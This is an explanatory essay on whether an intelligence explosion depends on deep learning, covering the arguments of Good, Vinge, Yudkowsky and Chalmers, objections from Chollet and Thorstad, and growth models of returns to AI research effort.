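# Does an intelligence explosion depend on deep learning?

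## What do "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "current paradigm" mean?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that occurs when AI systems that are good at research build better AI systems, which do better research in turn. Many writers call the same event the singularity. The idea goes back to the 1960s, long before deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. In deep learning, a training program adjusts the numerical weights of a many-layered neural network to reduce the network's errors. Most current discussion of an explosion concerns large language models, the deep learning systems inside ChatGPT and Claude. Some critics conclude that the case for the singularity fails if language models fall short, while defenders of the idea answer that it never depended on language models.

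The computer scientist Cal Newport put the critics' case in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026). He writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that scaling up language models "won't be nearly enough". By his account, AI companies reply that the models will work out the rest by programming better versions of themselves. Newport dismisses this as a trope that futurists have peddled since the 1960s. That date counts against part of the criticism, since an idea from the 1960s cannot have rested on language models. He objects that the idea never engaged with technical details of any kind.

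On the other side, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, grants for the sake of argument that language models can never match human intelligence, but denies that this means human-level AI is far away. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes goes further in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects the decisive systems to come from an approach that nobody has discovered yet. Newport and Byrnes could agree about every weakness of language models and still disagree about an intelligence explosion.

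### The explosion and the loop behind it

Definitions of "intelligence explosion" vary in strength. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* requires only "rapid and accelerating AI progress", and sorts explosions by what AI has to improve: software alone, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production.

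The strict definition makes an explosion almost impossible, because chips, energy and time all run out. Newport and the people he criticises are arguing about an explosion in the ordinary sense, a fast, machine-driven rise that stops somewhere. A mathematical singularity is a finite date at which a quantity would become infinite if its growth equation held for ever. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, points out that only hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity, has such a date, and that friction in finite systems typically bends the curve into an S long before then.

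Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI does research that yields better AI, which then does better research, with or without human help. Cunningham and colleagues say people use this term inconsistently too. The loosest definition covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost every technology, while the strictest requires a technology to have fully automated its own improvement. They prefer to ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress while the number of human researchers and the amount of compute (the computing power for training, testing and running AI) stay fixed. Full automation does not guarantee this, because automated researchers can slow down if each new idea takes more effort than the last.

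The word "self" is also misleading, because no single program has to rewrite itself. Genewein and colleagues describe a loop that can run through code and chip designs, through data that one generation of AI leaves for the next to learn from, or through a growing division of labour among many AI systems. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, improved through data alone, reaching superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by training on its own games while its design stayed the same.

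Three more terms describe where the loop is supposed to lead. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do roughly the full range of human cognitive work; Genewein and colleagues set the bar at the median person's level on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than people, or than large human organisations, at almost all such work. Their yardstick for it is unusually concrete. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it must finish perhaps ten times sooner. (The date stops the imaginary experts from building a superintelligence first and handing it the problem.)

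Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. It could be slow, and the term implies no particular cause, so a takeoff could happen with little recursive improvement. Genewein and colleagues list recursive improvement as one of four pathways, alongside larger models and computers, new algorithms, and large collectives of AI systems.

### Two other singularities

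Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have both talked as though the singularity had arrived. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that, as far as he knows, neither has defined the term. He goes through its competing meanings and concludes that the world in 2026 meets none of them. He does not rule out superintelligence, but thinks it very unlikely this decade.

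Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an early theorist of the intelligence explosion, distinguished it from two other ideas also called "the singularity". The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the main advocate of one of them. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argues that technology improves exponentially and that the pace of change itself doubles every decade. He estimates that, measured at the rate of progress in 2000, the twentieth century achieved about twenty years of progress and the twenty-first will achieve about twenty thousand. In his account, growth stays finite but becomes so steep that it looks vertical to an unenhanced human. His claim concerns a trend across many technologies, electronic and biological, so it does not depend on a machine that does research, and the failure of one technology would not refute it.

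Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) uses "singularity" differently, to mean a point at which "our models must be discarded". Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, reported that novelists trying to extrapolate honestly had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". His singularity is a limit on what people can predict. It follows from the arrival of greater-than-human minds, however they arise, and he names AI, computer networks, brain-computer interfaces and improved human biology as possible sources. Yudkowsky credits him with coining the word, although Vinge quotes a recollection of the mathematician John von Neumann speaking of an "essential singularity" decades earlier.

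As Yudkowsky observes, the modest versions of these ideas support one another, while the strong versions conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the state of the world in 2099. Vinge would say that nobody can predict that far ahead. A believer in the explosion would say that progress must depart from the old trend once machines do the research. The debate over deep learning is about this feedback loop, so "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" mean the same thing there.

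### How developers make a current model

The current paradigm is a series of steps for building an AI model, which Genewein and colleagues set out. It starts with a transformer, a neural network design from 2017 that takes in a sequence of text fragments and computes how each relates to the others. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers.

In pretraining, the network receives passages from an enormous collection of human writing and predicts what comes next. A training program measures the error in each prediction and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After a vast number of repetitions, the network has learned a great deal about language and the world, because this information improves its predictions, but it is still a poor assistant.

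Developers then tune the model, partly on examples of instructions with good responses and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task such as solving a mathematics problem or writing software. A test of the code or another model, for instance, scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage used to be a small part of training. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, training on artificial tasks and carefully selected data has begun to match and even overtake pretraining in compute use, so "text predictor" describes these systems less well than it did.

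When training ends, the developer freezes the weights. Users can get more out of the same model by letting it use more computation on an answer. It may write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce several candidate answers and pick one, and it can look up documents or run code. None of this changes the weights, so the model can't use what it worked out in one session in a later one unless someone stores the text and supplies it again.

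Frozen weights shape how recursive self-improvement works today. A deployed model can write training code, generate data or propose experiments, and stored notes and tools can make it more useful from one day to the next. But the weights themselves don't improve until someone trains a successor or tunes the model again. The time it takes to get from one AI system to its better successor is called the generation time.

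### How wide is "the paradigm"?

An Astral Codex Ten post raises the question of how new a paradigm AGI would need, if it needs one, and arranges the history of AI as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, multi-layer networks from 1967, modern deep learning from around 2010, the transformer from 2017, chatbots tuned on human feedback from 2022, and extended reasoning before answering from 2024. The first AGI will share an ancestor with today's chatbots somewhere on this tree, but people who say it needs a new paradigm rarely say where.

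In its narrowest sense, "current paradigm" means the language model just described. A broader sense includes all of deep learning, whatever the network predicts and whatever its architecture. An even broader sense includes any learning program on a digital computer, even one that learns by searching for logical rules and has no neural network.

A neural world model is a network that learns to predict how an environment changes, for example what a robot's camera will show after the robot pushes a cup. A planner can use these predictions to try out actions before taking them in reality. If "current paradigm" means language models, a neural world model belongs to a new paradigm, because it predicts states of the world rather than text. If the term means deep learning, it belongs to the current one, because training still adjusts the weights of a layered network to reduce error. If such a system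 became the first AGI, it would support the claim that language models were a dead end and undermine the same claim about deep learning.

The best-known sceptics hold different views. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may well come from deep learning but not from language models, while Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. Newport points out that AI is more than language models, and cites systems that beat people at games, study proteins and drive cars. His point holds only if "current paradigm" is used narrowly to mean language models, because AlphaGo, which defeated champions at Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are both products of deep learning.

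Genewein and colleagues instead distinguish evolutions of the paradigm from paradigm shifts. Evolutions are additions that large research communities are already pursuing with frontier-scale models: much longer memory, continual learning (a model that goes on learning during use), and training for reliable decisions in interactive settings. A paradigm shift would be a completely new architecture or way of optimising, perhaps with spiking neurons on brain-like chips. They report a relatively broad consensus that the present recipe is not enough for AGI, but they expect a paradigm shift mainly if the evolutions reach a limit.

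The distinction between evolutions and shifts is useful but imprecise, because it depends partly on how many people are working on an idea. Continual learning counts as an evolution even though it would eliminate the frozen weights in the paper's description of the paradigm. World models appear in both categories, as "robust internal world models" among the evolutions and as "explicit representations of world models" among the possible shifts. The claim that "AGI needs a paradigm shift" is therefore rather vague unless the speaker names the part of the current paradigm that must be abandoned.

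Small changes can also add up to large gains. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a system needs to reach a given level of capability. According to figures that Genewein and colleagues cite, the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has fallen by a factor of about three each year. Most of that reduction came from many incremental improvements, with few breakthroughs as large as the transformer.

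### Three senses of "depends"

The claim that an intelligence explosion depends on deep learning could be about whether an explosion can happen, how and when it would happen, or how fast it would be. Evidence for one of these claims can be irrelevant to another.

Whether an intelligence explosion is possible at all would depend on deep learning only if no other kind of intelligence could drive the loop of self-improvement. *Foom & Doom 1* cites the human brain as proof that a fairly simple core of intelligence exists. The brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, but it takes a separate argument to show that a machine with the same abilities would improve itself at an accelerating rate.

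The route to an intelligence explosion and its date depend much more on deep learning. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year: 1.5 times from cheaper hardware, 2.5 times from rising investment and 3 times from better algorithms. The hardware trend is six decades old and did not come from deep learning. The other two rates come from the past decade or so, and researchers measured the algorithmic one on neural networks. A forecast built on all three would lose much of its basis if deep learning stalled, and Genewein and colleagues regard forecasts beyond a paradigm shift as close to vacuous. Astral Codex Ten still tries to estimate when the next paradigm will arrive, based on the time that has passed since earlier discoveries.

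Takeoff speed is how quickly AI would go from human level to superintelligence. Byrnes expects a fast takeoff because he expects it to come from an undiscovered approach, and he thinks most researchers who work on language models underrate what real AGI could do. If he is right, a stall in language models would mean that takeoff comes later but is more abrupt.

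## What did the original arguments assume about how the machines would be built?

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that people would never need to invent anything after the first such machine, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

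Good skipped a step, because a machine that can design better machines than any human could might still be unable to design one better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies the missing step in *The Singularity* (2010). If people built the machine, then any machine better than those people can design is also better than the one they built. If greater intelligence makes for better design, the successor can design a better machine still, and so on. This leads to a series of ever better machines, but it doesn't establish how large each improvement would be or how much time would pass between them.

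To explain where the first ultraintelligent machine would come from, Good also assumed that whatever method reached the human level would go further if someone spent more on it. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought that for double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. Chalmers later made a similar assumption a separate premise of his argument.

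### Good expected a neural network

Good's argument does not depend on what the machine is made of, but he believed the first ultraintelligent machine was "most likely to incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry". He pictured millions of simple units working in parallel, in a machine that learned through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. Its designers would not have to solve every problem about meaning, because the network could pick up meanings as it learned. The machine would need to be good at ordinary language so that an instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor.

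Good's design resembles a modern language model in some ways but is very different in others. Good suggested giving many of the artificial neurons a tiny radio transmitter and receiver, so that two neurons on nearby frequencies would be connected and reinforcement would sharpen the tuning. A connection that helped make a neuron fire, or helped stop it from firing, would have a small chance of growing one step stronger, and one that stayed idle for long enough would have a small chance of weakening. Deep learning instead adjusts every weight to reduce the network's overall error.

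Good had been interested in such networks for several years by then. He had given an IBM research lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), on an early type of neural network. Good (1962) wrote that programming alone might not be enough, and that the machine might need partly random networks resembling the brain built into it.

In his 1965 paper, I. J. Good assumes "for definiteness" that the first ultraintelligent machine will have a large neural network, but he does not treat the network as essential. He allows that a machine made of reliable parts might just manage without massive parallelism, and he hopes his theory of memory and meaning will be useful even if the first machine has no such network. He does not guess how later machines will be designed, since other machines will have designed them.

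I. J. Good, who set out the original argument, expected the machine to be a network that learned by reinforcement, which is much closer to deep learning than to a program written by hand. This complicates the common defence that the idea can't depend on deep learning because it is older. But the network was part of his prediction about how the machine would be built, and his argument that better designers would build better machines doesn't require it. The argument also doesn't depend on his failed prediction that the machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

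### Vinge's four routes

By 1993 Vinge was no longer relying on one kind of machine. He described four routes to superhuman intelligence (AI, networks of computers and their users, brain-computer interfaces and improved human biology), and having several made him more confident that it would arrive. But by his own account, all except the biological route depend on better computer hardware, so they are less independent than they look. He based his dates largely on the hardware trend, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building AI from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing people.

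Vinge's account of how the singularity might fail to happen also depends on hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which would have left the computers of the day as much as ten orders of magnitude short. Vinge expected that, if the minority was right, hardware progress would flatten in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work. That would have undermined three of his four routes, including some that use no neural network. A failure of deep learning would do less damage, since none of the four requires it.

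### Seed AI

Yudkowsky's idea of a seed AI does assume a particular kind of machine. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as an AGI that improves itself by recursively rewriting its own source code without human intervention. It might start with very little intelligence and reach the human level or beyond after many rewrites. Its makers would therefore only have to get the starting conditions right.

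In the proposed mechanism, a program that understands its own code finds an improvement and makes it. The improved program may then find improvements that its earlier version could not, and the process repeats until there are too few to continue. Yudkowsky called this strong self-improvement, because the system making the improvements also gets better. He contrasted it with weak self-improvement, such as people adding to human knowledge while their brains stay much the same. He also thought that an AI could have a large advantage at programming, because its designers could give it something like a sense for code, whereas people evolved to see and handle objects.

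All this requires the machine's intelligence to be in a form it can read and edit. A trained neural network fits this requirement poorly because what it has learned is spread across billions of weights that nobody wrote. Those weights do not change until someone trains a successor, so recursive self-improvement in language models has a longer and more expensive cycle than Yudkowsky had in mind. The success of deep learning therefore has not settled whether the seed AI idea is right, and its failure would not either.

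The idea has difficulties. Yudkowsky (2006) told the researcher Eric Baum in a mailing-list message that many of his opinions had changed since he wrote about the design of general intelligence in 2002. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, analyses limits on computation that would restrict such programs. J. S. Hall identifies a gap in the logic. If people can eventually build a machine that is their equal, that machine could build its own equal, and so on for ever, without any gain in intelligence. For Hall, the crucial question is whether there is some level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit, and building an equal does not establish that there is.

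### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers tried to state the argument so carefully that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

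1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The argument concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the timetable is very long by the standards of the field. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

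The first premise does not refer to any technology. Chalmers supports it with two arguments. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it (simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour), and the result would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He mentions machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming as other possible routes, and doubts only that direct programming will be the one that works. He adds that the singularity idea does not require the AI to be a computational system.

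In 2012 Chalmers answered 26 commentaries in *The Singularity: A Reply*. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had objected that intelligence may evolve extremely rarely. Only a lucky species would be around to ask about it, so the human case is weaker evidence than it seems that evolution can easily produce intelligence. In response, Chalmers gave his argument from evolution a secondary role and relied mainly on his argument from brain emulation.

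If machine learning stalled and emulation were the main remaining support for the first premise, the premise could still come true, but slowly. Chalmers expected researchers to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for the rest of the brain's structure and one more for a body and its surroundings. He called these estimates conservative and "seat-of-the-pants". A forecaster who relies on them can still believe an explosion will happen eventually, but has little reason to expect one within a lifetime.

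### The extendible method

Chalmers's second premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. He calls a method extendible if it can easily be improved to yield more intelligent systems. If AI comes from an extendible method, its makers will soon extend the method and get AI+.

Chalmers gives reproduction as a counterexample. It is the standard way of making human-level intelligence, but getting better at conceiving babies does not make them cleverer, though genetic engineering might. Brain emulation has a similar problem. Beyond a certain point, a better emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same brain, and a perfect copy would have ordinary human intelligence. Emulated people could still be useful, since they might run on faster hardware, work in large groups, or help scientists understand thinking well enough to improve on it. Chalmers thinks that in each case emulation would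 help somebody find another method.

He thinks three methods probably do qualify. Programmers can nearly always improve a program written directly. Researchers who use machine learning can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training, and those who use artificial evolution can do much the same with the evolutionary process. So the second premise rules out some technologies but doesn't require any particular one. Deep learning, a form of machine learning, looks extendible by this test, but so would many designs that might replace it.

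The first two premises are in some tension. Chalmers relies most on brain emulation to show that AI is possible, but he doubts that emulation can take AI past the human level. He argues that people with emulations to study and employ would then probably find an extendible method. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about future research and much less certain than the claim that brains are machines.

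One objection to the second premise is that human intelligence is at or near a limit. Chalmers finds it implausible that evolution happened to stop there, and such a limit on all possible minds does seem like a strange coincidence. But a system that learns mostly by imitating human writing might level off near the writers' abilities, while one that learns from the results of its own actions would have no such reason to stop there. The objection can therefore be weak against AI in general and still have some force against one way of building it.

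### The proportionality thesis

The third premise contains the explosion itself. Chalmers imagines a series of systems, each of which creates one more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed amount. If the series continues, it eventually reaches AI++. To keep it going, Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

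How far the machines improve depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its predecessor, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. If the gains instead shrink as they do in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines improve forever but never get more than about 21% above the starting point. Both series fit Good's brief description, because both consist of machines that build better machines.

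The thesis also leaves out how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations would take about a century at two years each and about four years at one month each. Chalmers separately discusses a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design still faster ones, and traces the idea to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop this well short of infinity. He also points out that the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion are logically independent.

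The proportionality thesis doesn't refer to any particular technology, and Chalmers needs it to hold only for one class of systems that people can build, in which each member can make a better one for perhaps a hundred generations. He needs some measurable ability, such as programming, to be self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more of it, but he doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. Increases in that ability must also lead to increases in others that people care about, such as skill at science. Otherwise, the result might be an explosion in programming ability and not much else.

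This flexibility lets the argument move to another class of systems if one design fails, but it also makes the argument hard to test. The failure of one class is not evidence against all the others, and Chalmers does not show that the thesis holds for any particular class. He offers little evidence for it. He notes that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, but the difference in what they designed is enormous, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. A single comparison between two people cannot show that gains persist over dozens of machine generations.

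In his reply, Chalmers says that his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he is mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott came close, objecting that ever smaller increases reach a limit. Chalmers answers that his definitions rule out such a series, because every step must be at least a certain size. This is formally correct, but the disagreement then becomes whether machines can keep taking steps of that size.

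A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks in Berkeley parodied Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. In the parody, a superteacher is someone trained to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suspects that the parody fails because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because the capacity of the human brain limits what any teacher can achieve. Both explanations rest on facts about teaching. Since Good's argument has the same form as the parody, a believer in the intelligence explosion likewise needs facts about AI research.

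### Which objections apply to every kind of AI?

Some of the objections that Chalmers answered apply only to certain methods. Igor Aleksander argued that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds to design something more intelligent. This is a serious problem for writing an intelligent program by hand, but a much less serious one for machine learning or artificial evolution, which can produce abilities their designers don't understand. Arkady Plotnitsky argued that the brain and its evolutionary history may be too complex to reproduce. If he is right, this is a problem for brain emulation and artificial evolution, but other methods don't need to reproduce either the brain or its history.

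Selmer Bringsjord's objection is broader, since it would apply to deep learning and to any rival that runs on a digital computer. He argued that ordinary computers can never create machines of a higher computational class, meaning machines that solve problems no ordinary computer can. Chalmers replied that superintelligence does not require such a machine. If human thought is computational, mice and Einstein belong to the same computational class, and there is no reason to think Einstein is near the top of it.

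François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the deep learning software library Keras, argues in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that intelligence depends on the situation it operates in. A brain works as part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture, and children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal human abilities. On this view, improving the brain alone soon brings little benefit, because the surroundings become the limit.

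If Chollet is right about this, his point applies to every paradigm, including emulated brains. It counts more against an explosion from a single isolated program that rewrites itself than against one from a large population of AI systems with laboratories, tools and shared results. Chalmers had already answered similar points from Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen and Chris Nunn, who stressed understanding, embodiment and culture respectively. He replied that if bodies and cultures are necessary, designers can supply them, though this would take more resources. An explosion would then still be possible, but slower, because experiments in the physical world take time.

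Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied the same year that the real world is far more orderly than that average. Humans outdo chimpanzees at a huge range of tasks for which neither species evolved, so one mind can be much more general than another. Yudkowsky seems right, and the theorem does not set a ceiling on intelligence near the human level.

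In his essay, Chollet also objects that self-improving systems already exist and do not explode. Science produces knowledge and instruments that make further science easier, yet he sees roughly steady progress despite exponential growth in the number of researchers. This objection doesn't depend on how an AI is built, so it applies to deep learning and other approaches alike. But the comparison is imperfect, because science has improved its tools and added researchers while the researchers' brains stayed much the same. Good was describing a loop in which the researchers themselves get better, and in which more research could quickly supply more researchers.

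The economist Robin Hanson had used the growth of civilisation to make nearly the opposite complaint, that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant because rising IQ scores and cultural development would produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that three IQ points a decade is only 90 points in 300 years, which might reach AI+ but falls far short of AI++. Hanson and Chollet both argued from the slow process by which civilisation improves itself, and neither had an example in which the minds doing the research improved as fast as software does.

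The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most systematic case against the singularity hypothesis in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), arguing that it depends on implausible assumptions about growth. Good ideas get harder to find as a field advances, he points out, and economists have measured this effect in several industries. If the same happens in AI research, each generation of systems has harder problems to solve than the last, and a system that is 10% better may not be able to make its successor another 10% better. This is in effect an objection to the proportionality thesis, and it applies to any paradigm. How quickly ideas get harder to find could still vary between paradigms. A new approach might offer many easy improvements at first, as new fields often do, and become difficult later.

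Thorstad's point about bottlenecks depends more on how the AI is built. Progress that needs several inputs can move only as fast as the slowest one. If better AI requires long training runs and new chip factories, brilliant algorithms alone will not produce an explosion. Deep learning has this problem because it uses so much computing power. A seed AI that could rewrite itself on its existing hardware would avoid part of the problem, but nobody has built one that does so with much effect.

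Thorstad also appeals to physical limits, which constrain every machine, though how much they matter depends on how far away they are. Chalmers concedes that energy and physics will eventually end any explosion, but thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the limits. Thorstad is more immediately concerned with chips, which are increasingly expensive to improve and whose components cannot shrink much below a few atoms. That would slow any paradigm that needs ever more computing power, but would matter much less to one that used existing computers more efficiently.

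Chalmers has a fallback argument that avoids some of these problems. Even if there were little room for better algorithms, great speed and large numbers might produce something close to superintelligence. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Vinge was more doubtful about speed alone, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Chalmers can reply that he starts from minds that already do science. But a large number of fast machines would still need computing power, and they would still face Thorstad's problem that ideas get harder to find. Whether the extra researchers could make up for the extra difficulty depends on how fast each grows, and none of the original arguments gave those rates.

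## When does improvement feed on itself fast enough to explode?

AI research speeds up by its own efforts only if research labour grows faster than the research gets harder. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones put both rates into one equation, in a model of economic growth, and most recent models of an intelligence explosion start from it. For AI research it reads:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a system needs half as much compute to reach the same capability, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

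The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Jones allowed for λ below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's results and have to coordinate. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a staff of constant size would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. At β = 0.4, that percentage falls by about a quarter each time efficiency doubles. If λ is 0.6, keeping growth steady then requires about 59% more researchers for every doubling.

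The evidence that ideas get harder to find comes mostly from older industries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with its results across industries, products and firms, and found effort rising and research productivity falling everywhere they looked. To keep chip density doubling at the pace of Moore's law, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In *Should-Read*, a brief comment on an earlier version of the paper, Equitable Growth asks why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark for "harder". That is the right benchmark for an intelligence explosion, because the dispute is about whether the percentage growth rate would rise.

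### Replacing human researchers with AI

Suppose AI systems can do this research as well as people can. The available labour is then the compute that runs them, C, multiplied by their efficiency, so L = C × A. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. (This assumes that better algorithms make AI cheaper to run, and not only cheaper to train.) With C × A in place of L, Jones's equation becomes:

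dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with every improvement, even without more chips or people, and if λ is smaller, it falls. Researchers usually write the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Since β is positive, r exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, or equivalently when the exponent 1+λ−β exceeds 1.

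*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes r more plainly as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 1.5, doubling effort produces one and a half doublings of efficiency, and so of AI labour, which is more than the next doubling of effort requires. At r = 0.5, it produces only half of what the next doubling requires.

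The notation is easy to confuse because it varies between papers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) writes φ for 1−β and states the condition as φ + λ > 1. The threshold is 1 in every version, but the same λ and β can give different values. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 in the usual notation and 1.2 in Ord's.

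As an example using those two values, suppose efficiency starts out growing at a rate that would triple it in a year, and compute stays fixed. The first doubling takes about seven months, and each later one takes 87% as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to about 4.5 years, at which point efficiency becomes infinite in the equation. The table compares this with two other cases that start at the same rate.

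| λ | β | r | Exponent | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | Billionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.4 years | 4.3 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 6.3 years | 12.6 years | 18.9 years |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 13.6 years | 68 years | 283 years |

When r is 0.67, progress never stops, but each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. Efficiency has risen 32-fold by the date when the r = 1.5 equation reaches infinity, which is a lot of progress but not an explosion.

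The date of an explosion is less certain than the threshold for one. If "threefold a year" means that efficiency triples over the first year while accelerating, then growth must start more slowly, and the date moves from 4.55 years to 5.07. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, find the same ambiguity in their own example, where it moves the date from about 17 months to 19. When they also let improvements arrive at random, an explosion is still certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but the single date becomes a range of possible dates. Even for an observer who knew every parameter, the uncertainty about the time left would stay the same proportion of that time as the explosion approached.

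An r above 1 doesn't guarantee anything dramatic either. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) modelled computers that produce knowledge, which makes computers faster. When speed was proportional to knowledge, knowledge grew only exponentially, but when speed was proportional to the square of knowledge, knowledge became infinite at a finite date. In a sequel, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he found that any exponent above 1 has this effect, but that date gets later as the exponent approaches 1. By his formula, the example's 4.5 years become about 9 years at an exponent of 1.1 and about 91 years at 1.01.

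Diminishing returns, which Thorstad uses against the singularity hypothesis, are therefore not enough to rule out an explosion. It depends on how fast returns diminish, and the chip figures are less discouraging than they look. Chip density doubled about every two years, or roughly twenty times in four decades, while the number of researchers doubled a little more than four times. If the chips had been doing the research, r would have been close to 5. This calculation is crude because it leaves out the industry's growing spending on factories. For AI research, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, with a lot of uncertainty.

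Accelerating growth of this kind has fitted real data before. According to Ord, the economist Michael Kremer found that the human population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years, because more people had more ideas and those ideas supported more people. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to two thousand years of population figures, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. But population growth has slowed since the 1960s. A feedback loop can therefore depart from the curve even after following it for a very long time.

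### Many researchers or better ones?

Ord calls the result a labour explosion because the model describes a growing number of AI researchers, each as able as a person, rather than an increase in their intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and presumably would when that was more productive.

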